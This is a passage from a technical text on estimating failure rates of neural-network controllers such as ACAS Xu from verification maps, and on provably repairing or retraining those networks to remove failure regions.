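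These results apply to random movement. If an intruder flies a steady course towards a failure region, the danger grows as it approaches, and a long run of correct advice is no reassurance. Bishop also acknowledges that many of the faults he studied were large ones that the programmers had found during development, so they may not be typical of the faults that remain in finished software.

### Three regions compared

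The following example uses invented numbers. A fleet of drones has 200,000 encounters with other aircraft a year, and the developer has replayed 50,000 recorded encounters against the map. The network has three failure regions:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the domain | 4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Encounters that enter it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | None of the 50,000 recorded |
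| Entries a year | 4,000 | 20 | Up to 12 |
| Result of an entry | Nuisance turn | Near-collision, 1 time in 10 | Near-collision, 1 time in 2 |
| Harm a year | 4,000 nuisance turns | 2 near-collisions | Up to 6 near-collisions |

Region A is 80 times the size of region B, but it causes only unnecessary turns. It would still be the most harmful region if a near-collision were no worse than 2,000 unnecessary turns, so the ranking depends on a judgement about severity. Aviation certification rules avoid the need for such a ratio by grouping failures into severity classes, each with its own limit.

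Region C needs a different calculation because nobody has seen an entry. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the formula for the probability of at least one failure in n inputs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on each. The same reasoning applies to entries. If each encounter enters region C with probability p, the chance that n encounters all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

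(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is almost exact when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 50,000 encounters it gives 6 in 100,000, or up to 12 entries a year and, if half of them lead to near-collisions, up to 6 near-collisions. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. This agrees with software engineer Martyn Thomas's remark in the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that it takes about 200 days of testing to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 hours.

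The bound of 6 is only an upper limit, and the true number of near-collisions in region C could be zero. More recordings would lower the bound if they also contained no entries. Lowering it to the 2 near-collisions a year expected from region B would take 150,000 encounters in total, and lowering it to one near-collision in ten years would take 3 million, or 15 years of operation. A short trial without failures shows very little, because after 100 trials without a collision the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A verifier found five navigation agents unsafe after trials with this result.

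Region B's numbers are uncertain too. The rate of one entry in 10,000 comes from five entries in the recordings, and given random variation alone, that count is compatible with anything from about 0.65 to 4.7 near-collisions a year. Five entries are also too few to establish that one in ten ends in a near-collision. The developer can estimate that fraction by starting thousands of simulated encounters inside the region. The starting points should resemble real entries, because most aircraft may enter through the same side, where the region may be more or less dangerous than elsewhere.

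The rule of three also assumes that the encounters are independent. If the 50,000 recordings came from 500 flights over the same town, and the encounters on each flight were nearly alike, they might provide little more evidence than 500 independent encounters. The bound would then be 0.6 per cent, or 1,200 entries a year.

### When a fault is too rare to fix

The three regions differ so widely in frequency that the developer might reasonably leave some alone. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM examined the same choice for faults in ordinary software. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his figures for nine major IBM products, which sort the faults by how long a typical user would wait to meet one of them:

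| Average time to failure (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two because a class of faults causes failures in proportion to its size and frequency. The two rarest classes contain 61.6 per cent of the faults but cause 2.9 per cent of the failures. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4 per cent of the faults and cause 53.7 per cent of the failures. The proportions were nearly the same in all nine products.

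Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a fairly small number of frequent ones, which users find early. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, a typical user seemed better off waiting to install a fix until the fault caused trouble. A fix costs money to prepare and install, and it can introduce new faults. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he examined to earlier attempts to fix something else.

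This reasoning works well for region A, where the harm is slight and its frequency decides whether a repair is worthwhile. It works less well for B and C, because Adams counted how many problems a fault causes, and a near-collision is far worse than a crashed program. His times are also for a single user. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will appear about twice a year across 10,000 installations. If the drone fleet has 1,000 aircraft, region B causes each aircraft a near-collision only once in 500 years. A single operator may never see one, but the manufacturer should expect two a year.

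Adams's figures also come from a small body of evidence. Jones (2020), in the same mailing-list discussion, notes that most fault data do not include how much people used the software. IBM had such records because it charged customers by machine usage. But later work also suggests that the number of known faults is a poor guide to failures in use. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report on two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation. One possible reason is that testers had examined those modules most thoroughly.

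### When the operational profile changes

An entry rate is valid only for the conditions it was measured in. If the average wind at the drone's inspection sites rises from 6 to 7 metres per second with the same spread, the share of inspections in winds above 10 rises from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. Failures become about six times as common, even though the network and the map have not changed.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how such changes affect what developers can infer from testing. In his example, a program runs one block of code every time and then one of two branches, and all three blocks are the same length. If the tests use one branch 99 per cent of the time but real users divide evenly between the two, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by a factor of 17, because users run the rarely tested branch 50 times as often as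 the testers did. The bound stays the same if the tests divide evenly and the users do not.

In a mailing-list post, *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, Bishop gives a simpler rule, that the failure probability in operation is at most the tested value multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of input has become more common. If no kind of encounter becomes more than five times as common as in the recordings, the bound for region C rises to at most 60 entries and 30 near-collisions a year. But if the fleet starts to meet a kind of aircraft that the recordings do not contain, this factor is infinite and the recordings no longer give any bound. Bishop recommends adding tests for rare inputs, which makes the result less sensitive to a change in the profile.

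The network can also change the profile, because its advice affects where the aircraft goes next. A repaired or retrained network may steer encounters into a region that the old network rarely reached, so the developer needs to estimate the entry rates again after changing the network.

Researchers now face the same difficulty with language models, whose error rates differ from task to task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user whose work was nine tenths like the first test and one tenth like the second would get about 87 per cent of answers right, while a user with the reverse proportions would get about 59 per cent. The paper argues that an operational profile must therefore state how often each task occurs, not just list the possible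 tasks. It also warns that usage records may contain few examples of important tasks.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language-model agents, includes uncertainty about the profile in the calculation. It divides the possible tasks into classes and uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range instead of a single estimate for how common each class is. If m of M recorded tasks belong to a class, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2, region C's expected entry rate would lie between 0 and 4 in 100,000. The upper end is lower than the rule-of-three bound because the range is for the average estimate and is not a 95 per cent limit. After only 20 recorded encounters, the range would be much wider, from 0 to 9 per cent.

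### When somebody steers the inputs

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to make the network fail. An attacker with a copy of the network could run a verifier on it, find region C and fly an aircraft into position. One successful attempt a week would mean 52 entries a year, more than four times the statistical bound. The attacker could also choose the most dangerous point in the region, so more than the assumed half of the entries would end in a near-collision. A record of 50,000 ordinary encounters can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would cause an entry or how many of those entries would end in a near-collision.

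Sampling can also miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Pasareanu's team measured how easily small changes to the inputs alter the advice of an ACAS Xu network. The "clear of conflict" advisory was highly robust, and the turn advisories were more vulnerable. Statistical sampling gave similar results overall but missed some cases where a wrong advisory had a nonzero probability.

If the system could face an attacker, the developer has to ask whether someone could deliberately produce the inputs in a region, however rare they are in normal use. For example, the pilot of an intruding aircraft controls its speed and heading and, within limits, its distance and direction from the drone, but not the drone's own speed. The region's size still matters somewhat, because a very small region takes precise flying to hit. If an attacker can reach the region and has a motive, the developer should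 assume that the system will enter it.

### Rates too small to observe

The most serious failures may have to be so rare that testing cannot confirm their rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

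Littlewood and Strigini show that, for somebody with no prior knowledge of such a system, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion would take a billion hours of testing. Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence.

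Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. This calculation assumes a constant probability of failure per input, which Bishop's results contradict for gradually changing inputs. Butler and Finelli add that a changing probability would require even more testing.

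Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He says standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

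A map can reduce the amount of testing because it lets the developer measure separately how often encounters enter a region and how often those entries cause harm. Suppose one region must cause near-collisions in fewer than one in 10 million encounters. Showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million encounters without such a near-collision. But if 30,000 recorded encounters include no entries, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters enter the region. If 3,000 simulated entries produce no near-collisions, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than one entry in 1,000 ends in one. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 10 million. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent.

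This shortcut requires realistic simulations, and it works only for failures in regions that the verifier has labelled unsafe. A faulty sensor, or a danger that the property does not describe, can cause a near-collision even when the network's inputs are in a region correctly labelled safe. The limits that Butler and Finelli calculated still apply to those failures.

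## Repairing the network with a proof that the region is gone

If encounters often enter a failure region, or if failures there could cause serious harm, the developer may want to remove the region from the network. Provable repair changes a trained network and produces a proof that the property now holds on every input in the region. Ordinary retraining gives no such proof. The main difficulty is fixing the region without breaking behaviour that was already correct.

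### The repair problem

Let θ stand for the weights of a network N, R for the failure region and S for the set of permitted outputs. A repair looks for new weights θ′ that solve this problem:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖

subject to N(x; θ′) ∈ S for every x in R

The constraint guarantees that the failure is gone. Minimising the change in the weights is meant to preserve the network's other behaviour, but a small change to one weight can affect the output on every input. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) tested digit-reading networks that an earlier method had altered with the smallest possible changes to the output layer's weights. The changes were meant to erase a watermark, a set of odd images for which the network had learned planted answers. After the method changed the answers to 25 of these images, accuracy on ordinary handwritten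 digits fell from 96.8 to 6.7 per cent.

Researchers therefore measure the side effects of a repair directly. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, define two quantities for the old network N and the repaired network N′:

drawdown = accuracy(N, D) − accuracy(N′, D)

generalization = accuracy(N′, G) − accuracy(N, G)

D is a set of inputs that represents what the network already did well, and G is a set of inputs similar to the repaired ones. Neither set overlaps with the inputs the developer wanted repaired. A good repair has low drawdown and high generalization.

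A failure region on a map needs region repair, which corrects every one of the infinitely many inputs in the region. Point repair corrects only a finite list of inputs, such as the counterexamples from a verifier, and correcting only the corners of a region can leave errors inside it. In an example by Tao and colleagues, a small network must give an output between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. A point repair corrects both ends, with outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output bends in between and reaches 0.532 at input 2.

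### A repair worked out by hand

The first wall-inspecting drone keeps a distance of y = 5 − 0.5h, where h = max(0, x − 4) and x is the wind speed. It must stay at least 2 metres from the wall and fails in winds from 10 to 12 metres per second. Suppose the developer may change the output weight by a and the constant by b:

y = (5 + b) + (−0.5 + a)h

The ReLU is on throughout the failure region, so the output there is a straight line. If a straight line is at least 2 at both ends, it is at least 2 everywhere in between. This reduces the infinitely many inputs to two constraints:

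at x = 10, where h = 6: 2 + 6a + b ≥ 2

at x = 12, where h = 8: 1 + 8a + b ≥ 2

The developer wants the solution with the smallest |a| + |b|. Finding it is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The constraint at 12 simplifies to 8a + b ≥ 1. Increasing a raises the left side eight times as much as increasing b by the same amount, so the best solution is a = 0.125 and b = 0, which also meets the constraint at 10. The repaired network computes y = 5 − 0.375h, which gives a distance of exactly 2 metres in a wind of 12.

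The repair removes the failure region, but it also changes the drone's behaviour in every wind above 4. In a wind of 10, the drone stays 2.75 metres away instead of 2. The change exceeds 25 centimetres in winds above 6, the average wind in the earlier example. So the repair moves the drone by at least this much in half of all inspections to fix a failure that occurs in 0.4 per cent of them, which may be harmless or may ruin the photographs.

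By adding a second ReLU, the developer could avoid this side effect:

y = 5 − 0.5h + 0.5 × max(0, x − 10)

This network behaves exactly as before in winds up to 10 and stays at 2 metres in stronger winds. But it is larger than the original, and the developer needed the map to know where to put the new unit.

Both repairs leave the output exactly on the limit, where a rounding error could push it below 2. Minimal repairs tend to do this because moving the output past the limit would require a larger change to the network. Asking for a small margin is safer. For example, a required distance of 2.1 metres would raise a to 0.1375.

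### Keeping the ReLUs from switching

The calculation was easy because it changed only the output layer. A weight in a hidden layer affects both the value a ReLU passes on and the point at which it switches on. If the drone's hidden unit becomes h = max(0, (1 + c)x − 4), it switches on at a wind of 4/(1 + c) instead of 4. In a deep network, one such change can switch many later ReLUs on or off, and the problem is no longer linear. Finding a repair is then NP-hard even for a single layer. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that an earlier exact method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

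Their own method, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second copy calculates the output using those on-off settings, and the repair changes only this copy. Since the ReLUs can no longer switch, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer. A region repair then has four steps:

1. Cut the region into pieces on which the on-off pattern is constant.
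2. List the corners of all the pieces.
3. For each corner, write down the constraints that the weight changes in one chosen layer must satisfy.
4. Solve the linear program to find the smallest change, or a proof that no change to that layer of the second copy will work.

For the drone, the first copy switches the ReLU on at a wind of 4 regardless of c. Above 4, the distance is 7 − 0.5(1 + c)x, and the constraint at a wind of 12 gives c = −1/6. The distance therefore jumps from 5 metres just below a wind of 4 to 5.33 metres just above it. Fu and Li object to PRDNN because it can introduce such jumps. If the wind fluctuates around 4, this drone would keep moving back and forth by a third of a metre.

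The first step also limits the method. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only on one-dimensional lines and two-dimensional planes. Lines are useful for some problems, such as recognising digits in fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from clean images of digits to foggy versions of the same images, and required the network to classify every image along each line correctly. After a repair with 100 lines, accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits rose from 19.5 per cent to between 62 and 66 per cent, depending on which layer was repaired. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 2.4 percentage points for one layer and 5.9 for the other.

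### Adding a patch to the network

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty piece. It first finds the linear function p(x) that corrects the output on the piece with the smallest possible maximum change. It then builds a second function, g(x), which equals 1 on the piece and drops steeply to 0 outside it. The patch combines them:

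patch(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

K is a number at least as large as any value of p. On the piece, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch equals p(x). Where g is 0, both parts of the patch are 0 and the network's output does not change. A ReLU network is continuous, so g can't jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the piece, and the patch also affects a thin strip around it. Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, pieces that do not touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring pieces that satisfied the property still satisfy it.

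A patch covers a whole piece, which is the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern, including any that were already correct. For the drone, the piece runs from 4 to 12, so the patch would be no more local than the repair by hand. Larger networks have much smaller pieces but many more of them, and each faulty piece needs its own patch.

The repaired network can become very large as a result. Fu and Li repaired 87 faulty pieces in a network from HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. After they removed redundant parts, each patch averaged 66 parameters, but together the patches still almost tripled the network's original size of about 3,000 parameters. The growth is far worse in networks that process images. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE on 500 pieces of a digit-recognition network, the number of parameters rose from 150,210 to 318 million, and the network took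 a minute to process one image.

Tao and colleagues also dispute that the method is always sound. If two requirements conflict on the same piece, REASSURE can return a faulty network without reporting the conflict. The developer should therefore run an independent verifier on the repaired network, whichever tool produced it.

### Repairing a region from its corners

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, keeps the original architecture and introduces no jumps. Like PRDNN, it uses the fact that checking a region's corners is enough if the on-off pattern is the same throughout the region. PRDNN freezes the existing pattern, whereas APRNN changes the weights so that the whole region has a single pattern. It takes this pattern from a reference input and, layer by layer, requires every corner to match it. A final linear program then corrects the outputs at the corners.

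In the example with an output of 0.532 at input 2, this procedure first removes the bend between inputs 1.5 and 3. The output between those inputs is then a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4, so it cannot exceed the limit there.

Requiring a single pattern is much stricter than requiring the property itself, and sometimes no weights can meet that requirement. The number of corners is also a problem. A box has 32 corners with five inputs, 65,536 with 16, and more than four million with the 22 inputs of the navigation robots that Marzari and colleagues mapped. For ACAS Xu, Tao and colleagues kept the task manageable by dividing the domain of five properties into 27,600 small shapes with six corners each. APRNN then repaired one network for all five properties in 102 seconds.

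In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how APRNN performs as the number of variable inputs grows. They allowed some pixels of a digit to vary within a small range and required the network to classify every resulting image correctly. With fewer than ten variable pixels, APRNN lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by at most 1.28 points. With 16, it lowered accuracy by up to 20.13 points and took more than 12,000 seconds on average. Two of the 20 attempts failed, one because no solution existed and the other because the computer ran out of memory.

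### Changing the early layers

Ma and colleagues' own tool, ProRepair, avoids the corners and the fixed patterns. Roughly speaking, the early layers of a network turn the raw input into a list of numbers called features, and the late layers turn the features into a decision. ProRepair leaves the late layers unchanged and adjusts the early ones so that an input the network got wrong produces features that lead to a correct decision.

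To correct a single input, ProRepair draws a small box around the input's current features and computes bounds on what the late layers can output for the features in that box. If some of those outputs might be wrong, it shifts the box in the direction that improves them, repeating until the bounds prove that every point in the box gives a correct output. It then trains the early layers to move the faulty input's features towards the centre of the box.

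For a region, ProRepair uses bounds on the whole network to look for the input that violates the property most, and corrects it in this way. A verifier then checks the region. If the proof fails, the tool cuts the region in two and continues with the parts, up to a limit of 10,000. It cuts the range of the input variable for which width times estimated influence on the output is largest. On ACAS Xu, all 36 repairs succeeded with this rule, while always cutting the widest range succeeded on 34 and took more than twice as many steps.

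ProRepair returns a network only if the verifier has proved the property on every part. The proof is as strong as those of the other methods, but ProRepair does not try to minimise the change elsewhere, because its training step only measures how far the features are from the centre of the box. Ma and colleagues observed low drawdown in their experiments, but they do not guarantee it.

ProRepair can handle many more variable inputs than APRNN. It repaired the 16-pixel regions in less than a second each. When all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by a thousandth of their range, it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. The verifier's precision limits what it can repair. On colour photographs with 160 variable inputs, it succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts with a precise verifier and in none with the least precise one.

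Experiments have given conflicting results on which layers are best to change. Ma and colleagues argue that changing late layers distorts decisions about many other inputs, and they show a case in which APRNN lost nearly 40 points of accuracy while ProRepair lost 1.5. But when Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a photo classifier with PRDNN, changing late layers did the least damage. Fu and Li found that PRDNN did better on HCAS when it changed the first hidden layer than when it changed the last. A developer who uses PRDNN or APRNN should try several layers and compare the drawdown.

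Other work extends provable repair to different networks and requirements. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) uses output bounds that depend on the new weights, which again gives a linear program. The paper applies this method to image classifiers and to a version of the language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of a text. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees that a repaired vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, gives correct answers on a chosen set of images. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses unfair decisions, which Ma and colleagues had left to future work.

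### Local patches and repairs that generalize

Ma and colleagues compared all four methods on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur. Each repair had to correct 100 corrupted images. They then measured accuracy on clean digits and on 9,000 other images with the same corruption:

| Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits (mean over all networks) | Corrupted digits read correctly after repair (one network, 75.3% before) | Mean repair time |
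|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 1.8 points | 88.1% | 1.8 s |
| APRNN | 9.0 points | 80.3% | 269 s |
| PRDNN | 10.4 points | 76.7% | 9 s |
| REASSURE | 0 points | 75.4% | more than 4,000 s |

REASSURE did no damage, but it corrected almost nothing beyond the 100 images. In a similar test, Tao and colleagues got the same result with a simple lookup table, which stores the right answer for each listed image without changing the network, and so does not help with new foggy digits.

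The other three methods helped with new images because their changes also affect images outside the repair set. To correct a foggy 7 outside that set, a method has to change the network's output on an image that nobody specified. The same change may also affect a clean 2 that the network used to classify correctly, depending on how well the network's features separate foggy images from clean ones. ProRepair had a larger gain and a smaller loss in accuracy than APRNN and PRDNN, but only the purely local method lost no accuracy.

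The figures depend on who ran the test. APRNN lost only 1.3 to 2.7 points in Tao and colleagues' own experiments with foggy digits. Ma and colleagues tested two of the same three networks, but Tao and colleagues used only one kind of corruption. Fu and Li, Tao and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues each found that their own method performed best overall.

Generalization matters less for a developer with a complete map than it does for images, because the map contains every input that violates the property and the repair can cover them all. Nobody can list every foggy digit, so an image repair has to correct images that the developer has never seen. With a complete map, the developer can choose the most local method that is still practical. The number of pieces may rule out patches, however. Six of the VerticalCAS networks that Teuber and colleagues examined had more than 5,000 failing pieces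 each. Even at 66 parameters per patch, such a network would gain about 350,000 parameters, although the networks replaced the table to save memory.

Boxes that are slightly too large cause less trouble here than in retraining. If an unsafe box contains some correct inputs, the repair only requires them to keep satisfying the property. A repair can therefore include the undecided boxes, although each extra box makes a solution harder to find.

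### What researchers measured on ACAS Xu

The data used to train and test the original ACAS Xu networks are not public, so nobody outside the project can calculate a repaired network's accuracy in the usual way. Some researchers used substitutes, and others measured no loss at all:

| Method and who tested it | What the repair covered | Correct behaviour lost |
|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur | Ten flat slices, property 8 | 0 of 5,466 sampled inputs |
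| PRDNN, Tao and colleagues | 1,368 points in 24 boxes, five properties | 0.45% of 284 million inputs |
| APRNN, Tao and colleagues | The same 24 boxes in full | 0.60% of 284 million inputs |
| APRNN, Tao and colleagues | Whole domain of the five properties | Not reported |
| ProRepair, Ma and colleagues | Property 2 on 36 networks | Not reported |
| PRDNN, Fu and Li | 87 pieces of an HCAS network | 12.3 points of accuracy |
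| REASSURE, Fu and Li | The same 87 pieces | 0.1 points of accuracy |

The first four rows all concern the network on which Reluplex found a violation of property 8. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof covers two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional domain. These slices have no volume in that domain, just as a flat plane has no volume in a room, so the proof covers none of the failure region's volume. The repair did also correct 94.7 per cent of the failing inputs they sampled outside the slices. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on the failing inputs, made the network wrong on 650 of the 5,466 inputs it had previously got right.

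Tao and colleagues' 24 boxes do have volume, and APRNN proved the five properties on all of them. The repair also corrected all 169,625 failing inputs outside the boxes, but it broke 0.60 per cent of the inputs that had been correct. Because the network already satisfied the properties on most of its domain, that percentage amounts to 1.7 million of 284 million inputs. If Tao and colleagues sampled correct and failing inputs equally densely, the repair created about ten times as many failures outside the boxes as it removed there. A developer who repairs only the failure regions must therefore map the whole domain again afterwards.

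Repairing the whole domain at once, as APRNN did in 102 seconds, rules out new violations of the five properties, but the network's advice can still get worse. In the first four rows, an input counted as correct if the network satisfied the properties there, and the properties allow many different advisories. Only the HCAS experiment compared the repaired network with the advice it had learned from its training data. Agreement fell from 97.9 per cent to 85.6 per cent with PRDNN and to 97.8 per cent with REASSURE. HCAS is a smaller network than ACAS Xu, so the loss on ACAS Xu could be larger or smaller. But the PRDNN result shows a repair can succeed on every faulty piece and still change a large share of the other advice.

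ProRepair's 36 successful repairs took between 0.9 and 21 seconds each. In the same test, APRNN repaired 8 of the 36 networks. Ma and colleagues, who ran both tools, list the property 8 network among APRNN's failures. That is hard to reconcile with the result of Tao and colleagues, who had repaired the same network for five properties at once, including property 2. The two teams divided the domain differently. Ma and colleagues cut it into just over 500 parts, and it is harder to impose a single on-off pattern on larger parts.

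Ma and colleagues also describe a stricter version of Katz and colleagues' property 2. The original requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score. The stricter version requires it to get the best score, so the network has to select it. A repair that enforces this throughout the region overrides the networks' bias towards repeating the previous turn, and that bias was the reason for accepting violations of the original property. Ma and colleagues do not report how the repair affects the advice outside the region.

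Even without any training data, a developer could run the old and repaired networks on the same recorded encounters. Wherever their advice differs outside the repaired region, the developer can check which network is right.

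## Retraining on the failures and checking the new version

Provable repair calculates new weights directly, whereas retraining uses ordinary training to try to fix the failures. The developer adds the failing inputs to the training data, trains the network again and reruns the verifier, repeating these steps with any new failures. If a sound verifier eventually proves the property, the result is as certain as a provable repair. Until then the developer has no guarantee, because training only pushes the network towards the right outputs.

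### Whether the loop ends

The loop of retraining and verifying can go on forever, even for the first wall-inspecting drone. Its distance falls below the required 2 metres in winds from 10 to 12 metres per second. Suppose training changes only the output weight, and only by as much as it takes to fix the known counterexamples. If the verifier returns a wind of 11, training stops once the distance at 11 is exactly 2 metres, and the drone still fails from 11 to 12. If the verifier then returns 11.5, the drone still fails from 11.5 to 12 after retraining. A verifier that always returned the middle of the remaining region would halve it in every round and never remove it.

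A verifier that returned the worst input, a wind of 12, would end the loop in one round. With a safety margin that required training to reach 2.1 metres at each counterexample, the loop would end after three rounds, even if the verifier still returned midpoints.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when such loops are certain to end. They describe each round as two optimisation problems:

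verify: find the x in the domain that minimises s(N(x; θ))

retrain: minimise J(θ) subject to s(N(xᵢ; θ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ found so far

Here s is a satisfaction function, which is negative when an output violates the property. For the drone it could be y − 2. J measures how badly the network does its ordinary job. The full problem has a constraint for each of infinitely many inputs, and each round replaces these with a finite list. Their results depend on the model, the inputs and the counterexamples that the verifier returns:

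| Model | Inputs the property covers | Counterexample | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU | Box | Worst | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Bounded or unbounded | Any | No |

When a linear model is repeatedly verified and retrained on its counterexamples, the verifier eventually finds no new ones, because the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set and there are finitely many corners. In a neural network, the worst input can be anywhere in the set, and it can move whenever the weights change. If the inputs are unbounded, the counterexamples can keep moving towards infinity, so the loop may never end. The ACAS Xu properties have bounded inputs, which rules out this case, but nobody knows whether the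 loop must end for them.

In practice the theory looks too pessimistic. On ACAS Xu and other networks, Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that returns the worst counterexample with one that stops at the first it finds. Searching for the worst usually took fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and on ACAS Xu the one that stopped at the first was usually faster overall. In a talk on the work, they report that they never observed an endless loop, possibly because real training rarely stops exactly at the limit and so often leaves a small margin by accident.

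A developer should still set a maximum number of rounds. If the loop reaches that limit, the problem may be the property itself, as with the VerticalCAS requirement that no network could meet.

### Training on the whole failure region

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) uses exact reachability to compute all the flat-sided pieces of the failure region in every round, rather than collecting single counterexamples. For each corner of each piece, the method finds the nearest permitted output, shifts it slightly further into the permitted range, and adds the corrected example to the training data. The loop stops only when the network is safe and its performance is above a chosen threshold.

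In the published version of the paper, Yang and colleagues put the corners directly into the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = Σ ‖N(x; θ) − ŷ‖

The sum runs over all corners x, and ŷ is the nearest permitted output for each corner. The whole failure region therefore influences training, although only its corners enter the sum. Training moves the borders between the pieces, so the method recomputes the region after every 200 passes. A second variant adds the ordinary training error to the loss to discourage changes elsewhere.

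Yang and colleagues tested both variants on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one property. (Other papers count 36, which they attribute to rounding.) They compared them with ART, a training method that uses outer bounds on the outputs instead of exact regions:

| Method | Networks repaired | Mean agreement with the original | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regions only | 35 of 35 | 99.74% | 98.66% |
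| Exact regions and ordinary training error | 35 of 35 | 99.83% | 99.38% |
| ART | 33 of 35 | 94.87% | 88.74% |
| ART with tighter bounds | 35 of 35 | 96.23% | 90.38% |

Here "agreement" means the share of 5,000 random inputs on which the new network gives the same advisory as the old one. A mean of 99.74 per cent corresponds to about 13 changed advisories. Agreement falls even when the change is a correction to the advisory for an input in the failure region. Some networks agreed on all 5,000 inputs, but by the rule of three they could still differ on up to 0.06 per cent of the domain. The inputs are also spread evenly over the domain, unlike real encounters.

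For one network that violated property 2, Yang and colleagues also looked at properties 3 and 4, which it had satisfied before the repair. Their method barely changed the range of outputs for those properties, while ART changed the whole range.

Exact regions take time to compute. For 33 of the networks, a repair took about a minute on average. The other two networks violate properties 7 and 8, which cover much larger parts of the domain, and their repairs took about two hours and one hour respectively. ART took little more than a minute for each of these two.

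The same approach works when there are no correct answers to copy. Yang and colleagues retrained three rocket-landing controllers that had learned by trial and error. They started practice landings from the corners of each failure region and penalised unsafe actions. All 15 attempts produced a controller that provably met both safety properties. The average reward rose slightly in 11 of them, but in the worst case it fell by 16.5 per cent.

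### Counterexamples as penalties

SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, avoids computing the region. It uses a general optimisation program to look for inputs with a strongly negative satisfaction function, and adds a penalty for each one to the original training loss:

loss(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(N(xᵢ; θ)))

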